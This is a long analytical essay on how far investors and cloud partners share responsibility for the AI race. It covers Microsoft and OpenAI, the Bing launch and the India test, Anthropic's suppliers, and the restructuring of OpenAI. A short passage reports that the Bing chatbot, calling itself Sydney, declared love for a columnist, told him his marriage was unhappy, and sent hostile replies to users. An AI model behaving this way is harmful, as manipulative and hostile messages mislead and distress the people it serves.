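According to Shopifreaks' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testifies in Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which gave Azure a very large customer. In 2020 Microsoft also obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year, and it could build later models into its own products.

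The 2023 deal added a claim on OpenAI's profits. Fortune (2023) reported from the deal documents that OpenAI would in effect hand over control to Microsoft until it had repaid the investment "and then some". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment.

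The word "control" overstates Microsoft's formal power. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 without warning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, though Nadella then helped to bring him back. Microsoft received ordinary equity only in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and gave it about 27 percent of the new company, slightly more than the nonprofit's 26 percent. New share issues may have diluted Microsoft's stake since then.

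Nadella told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that he was proud Microsoft had taken the risk when "no one else was willing". That is a good answer to the charge that Microsoft profited unfairly, but it makes Microsoft more responsible for OpenAI's growth, because if nobody else would have paid, that growth depended on Microsoft's money. At the same trial, the judge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could have built powerful AI without substantial capital. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he compared the difference to that between an ant and a cat, and said that without funding "there is no big computer".

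Microsoft's internal emails make its money look somewhat easier to replace. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that executives worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon's cloud business. Nadella could still be right, since Amazon might have sold OpenAI computing power without investing a billion dollars in it. By January 2023, ChatGPT had been public for two months and OpenAI would have had far less trouble finding another investor, so Microsoft's first billion dollars probably made more difference per dollar than its last ten billion.

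The emails also suggest that Microsoft did not set out to fund something it thought dangerous. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips. Musk and Open Philanthropy could not have claimed this kind of doubt, but it became a weaker excuse for Microsoft over time. By 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI were designing a joint process for reviewing the safety of new models, which would have made little sense unless Microsoft thought the models could do harm.

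### The launch of Bing

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. That day, Nadella told The Verge he hoped Google would respond and wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

Within two weeks the chatbot had become notorious. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it produced messages giving its name as Sydney, declaring its love for him and telling him he was unhappily married. Roose wrote that he felt "deeply unsettled", according to Mollman (2023). Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns, because messages like these tended to appear in long ones.

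Some users had seen similar behaviour months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Microsoft had been testing a chatbot there under the name Sydney, and that users were complaining about it by November 2022. Fortune (2023) describes hostile replies to one user in India. Scott defended the launch by saying that problems like Roose's were "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but members of the public in India had already reported similar problems.

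Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on earlier models, and that the lessons had informed the new Bing. If the Indian version ran on an older model, the new one might not have shared its faults. Even so, hostile replies were an obvious thing to check for before launch. Either Microsoft checked and thought the remaining risk acceptable, or the complaints never reached the people who decided when to launch.

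OpenAI had reportedly given Microsoft a more direct warning, but Microsoft went ahead with the launch. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article, which said that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to slow down. According to the Lokmat Times, OpenAI warned that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time.

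But OpenAI had also put pressure on Microsoft by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, while Microsoft was preparing its own chatbot. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder". Others thought that watching how the public used ChatGPT could benefit Bing. Although the two companies were partners, each company's product would attract more attention if it came out first.

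It is harder to say how much the Bing launch hurried Google. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event, so the launch itself cannot have prompted it. But news reports had described Microsoft's plans since early January, so Google may have been trying to announce first. It opened Bard to the public in March. An article on the AI Now Institute's website says that ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release their products, and quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, who calls the competition "a race to the bottom". If ChatGPT was the main cause, Bing may have brought Bard's release forward by a few weeks or not at all.

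Nadella's remark still matters to how we judge Microsoft. Companies usually foresee that rivals will respond to a new product, but he said openly that he wanted Google to. He had an ordinary commercial reason, since Google dominated internet search, and competition regulators generally welcome a challenge to a dominant company. Few people would have objected to making Google hurry if Bing had only been a better way of ranking web pages, but the contest had moved to a technology that neither company could reliably control.

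### The test in India

A more serious allegation came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, before the launch. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to the article, Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. He said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

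Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this in June 2024. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft has reportedly since confirmed that GPT-4 was part of the tests. If so, Shaw was wrong about the model, and the main remaining question is whether anyone approved its use.

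The *Wall Street Journal* later gave an account similar to Kokotajlo's. According to Windows Central, it reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that one of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. OpenAI's lawyer disputed the allegations. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the *Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one.

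These accounts are not independent. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and the later versions draw on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out in 2024 that the India test was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the *Times* article. The trial did not resolve the matter. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified about safety reviews, but The Next Web reports that she described a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. OpenAI released that model about a year after the test, so the report seems to combine two incidents.

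Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" may mean that no formal joint board existed in 2022. But Microsoft says in its own account of its safety policies that it and OpenAI established the board's processes in 2021, so a review procedure existed, whatever the reviewers were called. Microsoft could still argue that a small test was not a release. However, the policy calls for review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and testing a model on the Indian public looks very much like deployment.

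The test probably did little direct harm. Some people in India received rude messages from a chatbot, and GPT-4 later went on general release without catastrophe. The allegation is serious because it suggests that Microsoft, which helped to run the review and stood to gain from a quick launch, could skip the review when it was in a hurry. The safeguard would then have worked only when Microsoft was willing to wait. OpenAI would share the blame, because according to Kokotajlo the board found out and let the launch continue.

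### Who pressed whom

Musk's lawyers obtained many of Microsoft's emails, and Nadella and Scott both testified. Reports of Nadella's testimony do not mention Microsoft telling OpenAI to release a model by a particular date. Musk's side had good reason to publish anything that embarrassed Microsoft, and GeekWire notes that the exhibits are a partial record chosen to support his claims. But his case was about a charity's purpose, so his lawyers had little reason to look for release schedules, which weakens the evidence that Microsoft set no deadlines.

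The most suggestive evidence of control was Nadella's statement, in a podcast interview after Altman's dismissal, that Microsoft was not "hands off" but "below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer asked him about it, Nadella answered that he had been talking about technology, and meant that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed. This is plausible, since customers were anxious that week about whether their services would survive.

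Nadella tried to influence who governed OpenAI. After Altman's return, he objected to two candidates for the board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One was the former head of Google's cloud business, and the other was a venture investor who had been an Amazon director. According to GeekWire, he said that OpenAI had asked for his views and could have ignored them. His objections are weak evidence about whether he wanted faster releases, but they show that Microsoft used its influence in this case out of concern about commercial rivals.

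OpenAI did not need much pushing. Altman's email about Stability shows that he was already trying to beat other start-ups before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft had its own reason to hurry. According to The Next Web, Nadella feared that it would become the next IBM, a once-dominant company that others had overtaken. On this evidence, it seems more likely that two ambitious companies encouraged each other than that Microsoft forced a reluctant OpenAI to move.

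### When a partner becomes an author of the race

A partner can rush an AI company by demanding launch dates, by supplying computing power on terms that reward speed, or by launching a product first. Suppose two ferry companies race each other across a foggy channel with passengers aboard. A lender tells one captain that he will lose his ship unless he docks by noon. A coal merchant who knows about the race sells him fuel at the usual price. A part-owner of the captain's company enters a boat of his own. All three make a collision more likely, but they are not to blame in the same way.

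Investors help to decide how fast an AI company moves. If Microsoft had made its funding depend on release dates, and OpenAI had cut its safety testing to meet them, Microsoft would have been close to a joint author in Lepora and Goodin's sense. Nobody has shown that Microsoft set such a condition. The $92 billion return target is much weaker evidence of pressure to launch. OpenAI could meet it only by selling a great deal, but the company would still be free to decide when a product was ready.

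The coal merchant is a contributor. He did not choose the ferry's speed, and he would be just as happy if it arrived safely an hour late. Microsoft was in roughly this position when it supplied OpenAI with computers, although its contribution was unusually central, as Sutskever's comparison implies. It also shared in the profits, which gave it a stronger interest in OpenAI's success than an ordinary supplier has. Under complicity theory, Microsoft must therefore justify supplying the computers, and it is not enough to say that it only sold computing power.

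Microsoft was directly responsible for launching its Bing chatbot, because it was acting as a competitor rather than as a funder. Its investment in OpenAI is almost irrelevant here. It would have been just as much to blame if it had licensed the same model without owning any part of OpenAI, and launched it on the same day after the same warning. The investment matters because it gave Microsoft early access to GPT-4, and so the chance to launch first.

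The strongest charge against Microsoft is therefore about what it did with the technology. It is also easier to prove than most accusations against funders, because the launch was public and Microsoft chose the date. It is harder to say how serious the charge is. If Google would have released Bard in March 2023 anyway, Microsoft took a careless risk with its own users but hardly accelerated the race.

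### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft can point out that it set up a safety review with OpenAI before any law required one. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and Microsoft says they applied the process to several frontier models, including GPT-4. None of the donors had obtained anything comparable. Karnofsky had one vote on a board that did not always hear about launches. If the India test was an isolated lapse, the review process may still have done more for safety than a board seat.

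Its other argument is that companies learn what is wrong with a product by letting people use it. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", as NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports. Bing offers some support for this. Microsoft first released it to a limited group, found that long conversations went badly, and shortened them within days. An early failure that hurts few people can also warn the public and regulators before more powerful systems arrive. Nadella described the partnership as a way to "democratize" AI, and millions of people did gain access to a useful tool.

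The NYU article criticises this approach and argues that new systems should stay in the lab until their developers have fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, that standard might keep every chatbot off the market, since nobody knows how to test one fully. Mehdi's argument works when the worst likely result is an unpleasant conversation that the company can quickly prevent from happening again, but it works badly for a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers, because the first failure may do serious harm before the company can fix the problem.

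The argument also depends on someone reading the results. Microsoft had already let people in India use Sydney, and their complaints did not prevent the same kind of trouble in February. People who joined the queue for the new Bing had also consented to try something they knew was experimental, whereas users in India may simply have been searching the web.

A good case for wide release does not justify releasing early. Microsoft would have learned as much from its users in April 2023 as it did in February, and it could have spent the extra weeks on the problems OpenAI had raised. It would have lost its lead over Google by waiting. A company may reasonably care about that, but it cannot present losing its lead as a loss to safety.

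### Amazon, Google and Broadcom at Anthropic

Amazon and Google have a similar relationship with Anthropic. They own large stakes in it, rent it computing power, sell its Claude models to their cloud customers for a fee, and offer rival models. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The Broadcom figures come from Zinner and from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

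| Partner | Stake in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to | Partner's rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 percent, without votes | Spend at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | Nova |
| Google | 13.4 percent, without votes | Spend at least about $121 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 | Gemini |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock, without votes | Pay for equipment, with up to $42 billion of loans available at 9 percent | None |

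Even without votes, a supplier can put pressure on a lab through its contracts. Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google the minimum amounts, which average about $28 billion a year over the contracts, whether or not it uses the computers. A lab with such bills needs steady sales. During a six-month pause, Anthropic would still owe about $14 billion to these two companies alone, so it could feel unable to afford a delay even if neither company mentioned a release date.

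Broadcom, by contrast, adds the interest on its loans to the debt instead of collecting it in cash, which gives Anthropic more time at first. But $10 billion borrowed on these terms would grow to about $15.4 billion after five years, so Anthropic can earn the revenue later but will need more of it. Google's financing came closest to a demand for speed. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A lab about to miss a revenue target has a reason to release its next model sooner, even though the target has nothing to do with safety.

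Some of this pressure eased in November 2026. When Anthropic listed its shares, it also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies that make or supply computing equipment: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Google and AMD had already promised money on certain conditions, and their purchases counted towards those commitments. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. According to Zinner, the two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. Anthropic no longer has to meet any target to get that money, but it can also spend it sooner.

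Microsoft now owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such stakes could make an investor less eager to race. If Google launches a product that takes $100 of profit from Anthropic, Google bears about $13 of the loss through its 13 percent stake, and it may also lose some cloud fees. A company that owned all of its rivals would have no commercial reason to hurry past them. But at 13 percent the effect is small, and Google still has far more to gain from Gemini's success than it would lose through Anthropic.

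Regulators see that kind of softened competition as the danger. The FTC ordered five companies to disclose information about the partnerships, and a year later, in January 2025, it released a staff report. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, said that such deals could lock labs in, deprive start-ups of essential inputs and reveal sensitive information. She told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic concedes much of this in its prospectus, warning that its cloud partners can see its prices on their platforms and may put their own need for computing power, or that of other labs they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

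The FTC was asking whether the partnerships leave too little competition, whereas someone worried about an AI race fears too much. A partner that limited start-ups' access to chips would harm consumers but might also slow the race by keeping new labs out. The commissioners disagreed about the report. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported it only in part and stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. Neither position settles whether the partners make AI more dangerous. The report is better evidence of the partners' power than of whether they have used it to speed up AI development.

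Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights they could use to pressure it, but as Zinner points out, this does not show that any supplier has done so. Unless evidence of such pressure emerges, Amazon and Broadcom are best seen as contributors to whatever race Anthropic is running. Amazon is also racing itself, through Nova. Google is racing on a much larger scale because it owns a frontier lab, and it would be just as responsible for how fast it develops Gemini if it had never invested in Anthropic.

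Suppliers could also use their power to encourage caution. Amazon and Google could agree to suspend Anthropic's minimum payments during any pause it makes for safety reasons, removing one cost of stopping. Google could replace revenue targets with conditions about testing. Such terms would cost the partners money, but would also give their own models an advantage if only Anthropic slowed down, so the terms would be more credible if the partners accepted the same restraint. A partner that believes the race is dangerous and could make a pause affordable is harder to excuse for doing nothing than a small shareholder who can only sell.

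## OpenAI's venture investors and the fight over who controls the company

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but venture firms bought stakes too, beginning with Khosla Ventures in 2019. All of them accepted unusual terms: a nonprofit board would control the company and could put its mission ahead of their profits. In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman, and several investors helped to get him back. Within a year, investors were making new funding conditional on changing this structure. They may therefore have not only paid for OpenAI's growth but also helped weaken a structure that was supposed to let the company slow down.

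### The terms of 2019

OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and that no existing legal form would let it raise the money while protecting its mission. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. If a $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

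TechCrunch reported the worry that returns were "limited" in name only, since very few investments grow a hundredfold. But venture firms depend on the few that do. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021), a survey of the industry, gives the example of Accel, which invested $12.7 million in Facebook in 2005 and made more than $9 billion, about 700 times its money. Under OpenAI's hundredfold cap, Accel would have kept $1.27 billion.

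The terms on control were stricter. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their entire investment. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, and perhaps pay investors nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

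Later agreements contained equally blunt warnings. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The 2023 agreement for Aestas, LLC, a holding company for stakes in OpenAI, opens with a warning that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to try. Investors who signed these agreements could not later claim to be surprised that the board was in charge.

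### Five days in November

Three directors, including Reid Hoffman, left OpenAI's board in 2023, and nobody had replaced them by November. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no public examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

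The investors had no votes, so they could only persuade or threaten. Over the weekend Microsoft and Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, pressed for Altman's return, and Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital reportedly did too. Investors drew up a list of possible new directors in case the current ones resigned. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, said he wanted Altman back at OpenAI but would support him in whatever he did next. Some investors looked into suing the board, although they had all agreed that the mission came before their returns.

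At first none of this worked. Nadella mediated talks on Sunday, but that night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

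By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo kept his seat on the board, where he was joined by Lawrence Summers, an economist, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who had been on the investors' list. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, when a law firm concluded after an investigation that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

### Investors or staff

Altman's dismissal put in doubt a sale of employees' shares. Thrive was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Employees could not easily sell any other way, since holders under the Aestas agreement needed the company's consent to transfer their interests. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

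Some employees may have signed the letter for the money. Others were loyal to Altman or angry about a decision nobody had explained to them, and Toner later said many feared retaliation if they did not support him. The signatures do not show which of these reasons mattered most.

The timing suggests that the staff had more influence than the investors. The board hired Shear despite two days of lobbying by investors, but gave way within about two days of receiving the staff's letter. Investors had, however, made that letter much more threatening. Thanks to Microsoft, employees could leave together without losing their income, and Thrive's offer gave them a financial reason to want the company restored to how it had been.

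*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the episode to revise the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory that takeover bids lead public companies to gradually drop their social commitments. In their theory, a bidder offers a high price and plans to raise profits by weakening those commitments. Each shareholder knows her small holding will not decide the outcome, so she feels no responsibility for it and sells. So managers who want to keep their jobs weaken the commitments before any bidder appears.

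OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders of this kind by giving them no votes. The chapter argues that the danger came instead from "superstakeholders", meaning suppliers and employees who also stood to share in future profits. This explanation fits the events of November better than one in which venture capitalists seized control. It also makes the investors' role harder to judge, because much of their influence came through employees who had every right to resign.

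### Money with conditions

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Thrive led the round, and Khosla Ventures, Microsoft and the Japanese investment company SoftBank took part. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure and remove the cap on profits within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year. Keeping the old structure would therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion from that round, and perhaps the earlier $6.6 billion.

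By then the cap was close to limiting early investors' returns. SoftBank's round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, which, ignoring the effect of new shares, would have been a hundredfold return for someone who had bought in when the company was worth $3 billion.

OpenAI had its own reasons for this change. In December 2024 it said its board was looking for the structure that would best serve the mission and give the nonprofit a lasting income, and it argued that investors putting in this much money wanted ordinary shares. Still, directors who will lose $20 billion if they refuse or take too long are poorly placed to decide whether a safeguard is worth keeping.

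OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Opponents responded with Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which quotes Altman's 2020 remark that capturing all future value was "for sure not okay for one group of investors". The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, spent almost a year in talks with OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that these talks left the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation.

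| | Terms of 2019 | Terms since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can replace them |
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first investors | No cap |
| Nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | 26 percent at the start, with a right to more shares later |
| Directors' duty | The mission comes before profit | Weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, except on safety and security, where only the mission counts |

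According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Employees and investors other than Microsoft together got 47 percent. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of 2025.

Investors got the cap on their profits removed, as they wanted. This probably affects who becomes rich from AI more than how fast anyone builds it, since an investor still far below a cap gains as much from speed as one without a cap. The change in the directors' duty matters more. If they consider delaying a product for a reason that does not count as safety or security, such as its effect on jobs, they must now take investors' losses into account. The nonprofit can overrule the company, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board.

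### When an investor weakens a safeguard

An investor who worries about a lab can defend funding it on the grounds that its board had the power to stop its work. If he later helps to weaken that power, he loses this defence for the money he has already invested as well as for any he adds. On Lepora and Goodin's theory, he also becomes more complicit, because he has helped to decide how the lab will operate.

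This applies most clearly to Thrive, which bought into OpenAI under the old terms in 2023 and then led the 2024 round that set a deadline for changing them. Khosla Ventures had also accepted the old terms, in 2019, and joined the 2024 round, but the lead investor usually negotiates conditions that the others accept. SoftBank first invested in 2024, when OpenAI was already planning to restructure. It shares responsibility for the pressure, but a new investor who asks for better terms before paying has not broken a promise.

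If investors are responsible only for the difference each one made, the charge against them is weaker. OpenAI had plenty of willing investors, and if all of them wanted ordinary shares, no single firm's demand changed the outcome, just as no single bomber crew changed the outcome at Dresden.

The investors can also reply that people often renegotiate contracts, and that OpenAI agreed to the new terms. That reply would be enough if the old terms had protected only the parties who signed them, but their main purpose was to protect the public, which was represented in the negotiations only by the attorneys general. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still paid in full, which suggests that it cared more about its returns than about removing the board's power. Investors who push against a safeguard and are partly held back do less harm than they might have, but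 they can't take credit for what the regulators prevented.

The crisis of 2023 raises the same issue less clearly, because the directors had not said that they were stopping a dangerous product, and a reasonable investor could think they had blundered. Investors who agree to let a board decide may still criticise its decisions. But suppose the backers of a mountain expedition agree that the guide may turn back whenever he chooses. When he does, one backer calls him a fool, while another offers the porters full wages to carry on without him. The second backer has kept to the terms of the agreement but defeated its purpose.

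Khosla was closer to the first backer. Microsoft was closer to the second, because its offer would have moved OpenAI's staff to a company with no nonprofit above it. Microsoft could answer that the staff were leaving anyway and that it was protecting a very large investment. This explains why it acted, but the 2019 terms were meant to let the board act against investors' interests.

### What the United Nations expects of investors

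The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer another way to draw these distinctions. They are not binding law. The United Nations asks companies to look for harms to human rights that they might be involved in, and separates three kinds of involvement:

- **Causing harm:** the company's own conduct is enough to produce it. The company must stop.
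- **Contributing to harm:** the company helps to bring about harm together with, or through, someone else. It must end its contribution and use whatever influence it has to reduce the harm that remains.
- **Being directly linked to harm:** the company has not contributed, but a business partner does harm that is connected to the company's products, services or operations. It should use its influence, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

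The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, has explained how this applies to banks. A bank contributes to harm if its decisions make a client's harmful act more likely, though trivial effects do not count. For example, a bank contributes if it funds a construction project that will clearly drive people from their homes without doing anything to make its client prevent this. If it is one of several lenders to a client that breaks agreed safety rules, it is only linked to the harm. But if the bank learns of the problem and goes long enough without taking reasonable steps, it can become a contributor.

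By analogy, an investor who only holds a stake in OpenAI would usually be linked to any harm the company does with that money. One who made funding conditional on a weaker duty to the mission could be a contributor if the weaker duty makes harm more likely, which nobody has yet established. An investor who knows of a serious danger and says nothing also cannot remain merely linked to the harm indefinitely.

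The principles apply to possible harms as well as actual ones. Under them, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right, so an AI catastrophe would be as severe as a harm can be. The principles are less helpful when the probability of a harm is disputed, and probability is what investors and their critics disagree about most.

### Whether venture firms check

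The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) counts venture capital funds among the investors with human rights responsibilities, and concludes that most investors need to do much better. Amnesty International has twice tried to find out what venture firms do about human rights.

In 2021 Amnesty International wrote to 50 of the largest venture firms and three start-up accelerators, which train and fund young companies. Six replied. Only one of the 53, the London firm Atomico, had human rights checks that might have met the UN standard. Eight others said they made some checks but gave too little detail for Amnesty to judge them. Amnesty found no evidence of any checks at the remaining 44.

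Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), written with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, looked at two accelerators and the ten largest venture firms that had invested in generative AI. None answered Amnesty's letters. Amnesty scored each investor out of 16 on its public commitments, policies, checks before investing and help for companies afterwards. Techstars got 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. The other nine got zero, including Sequoia, Tiger Global and Founders Fund, which was DeepMind's first large backer.

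A zero means that Amnesty found nothing in public documents, so a firm that checked carefully in private would have scored the same as one that made no checks. The surveys also concentrated on harms such as bias, loss of privacy and disinformation, so a firm could do well without ever asking whether a lab might cause a catastrophe. Neither Thrive nor Khosla Ventures was in the 2023 sample. Still, the results show that large AI investors rarely tell the public how they weigh such risks, which makes it difficult for them to prove later that they took care.

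### The investors' reply

Venture capitalists mostly invest other people's money, including that of pension funds and university endowments, and have a legal duty to look after those clients' interests. Most start-ups lose money for their investors, so a fund relies on one or two great successes to cover its losses. A manager who gives up most of the gain on OpenAI for the sake of the public may be giving up money that would have helped fund teachers' pensions.

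This is a serious argument against donating clients' profits, but it has limits. Managers could have declined to invest in OpenAI if the cap was bad for their clients, and those who accepted it could have told clients what they were buying. A duty to clients also cannot justify imposing a grave risk on others that the clients would have no right to impose themselves. And managers usually keep about 20 percent of the profits, so they are defending their own income too.

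Investors also argue that AI will do enormous good. After the board dismissed Altman, Khosla wrote that the directors' misguided effective altruism could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz also holds OpenAI shares, went further in a 2023 essay, claiming that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that a campaign against technology goes by names such as "tech ethics" and "risk management". If they are right about the benefits, a board could do harm by stopping a lab for a bad reason. But Andreessen assumes that AI is safe enough to develop quickly, and risk management is supposed to test whether it is.

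Others doubt that the catastrophe is likely. Khosla has said that falling behind China is a far greater danger than AI turning on people. How far such doubt excuses an investor depends on how carefully he examined the evidence. OpenAI itself warned in 2019 of machines pursuing badly specified goals and of rapid change that people could not control. Its investors had reason to examine that warning before they pressed for changes to the structure OpenAI had built in response.

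### Money from Gulf states

Some of the money comes from governments. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points out that Abu Dhabi also owns part of Anthropic, which argued in May 2026 that democracies, not authoritarian states, must lead in AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told his staff in 2025 that he was unhappy about enriching dictators, but that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from it.

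A small non-voting stake gives a government little control over a lab, though a lab that depends on the government's money may hesitate to offend it. Governments have less excuse than venture firms for ignoring human rights, because international law binds them directly. Their wealth also makes other investors easier to replace. If a private fund refuses to invest in a lab because of concerns about the AI race, it will slow the lab very little if a state fund is ready to buy the same shares.

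## Anthropic's first investors and one who declined

An investor in a frontier lab can nearly always say that someone else would have funded it. Anthropic's early backers have had to defend that claim more carefully than most. They knew they were funding another competitor, and they feared what competition might do. One of them later debated the decision in public with a man who had turned down the same investment.

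### The first two rounds

In May 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei's new company, Anthropic (2021), announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, who had already backed DeepMind, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Dario Amodei said the company aimed to build more capable systems and then deploy them, though he expected to concentrate on research at first. Readers of the announcement could therefore tell that Anthropic would do more than study safety.

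Tallinn told Semafor he was glad to see a company focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", because another lab might speed up the competition. He did not take a board seat. He wanted a director who shared his worries, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in about 2024.

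Moskovitz became a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces his statement to the *New York Times* that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He reportedly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. A writer who spoke to Dario Amodei in October 2022 came away with the same impression, but some Anthropic employees later said that this had never been an explicit commitment. If they are right, Moskovitz made the same mistake as Musk, who relied on an understanding about OpenAI that he never got in writing.

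In its second round, in 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million when it had about 40 employees. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, according to Anthropic, and Tallinn invested again. FTX put in $500 million, about four times the entire first round, for non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried also gave money to other efforts to reduce the risks of AI.

FTX collapsed that November, after Anthropic had received the money, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers. Mathews and Goldman report that Anthropic shares from FTX's holding sold for $884 million in 2024, and that the proceeds went towards repaying those customers. FTX's bankruptcy estate seems to have made a second sale, so its total was probably higher. Some of the customers had apparently helped to pay for a frontier lab. Dollar for dollar, their money bought as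 many chips as anyone else's, but they are not to blame, because they neither knew about the investment nor chose it.

### Wei Dai's refusal

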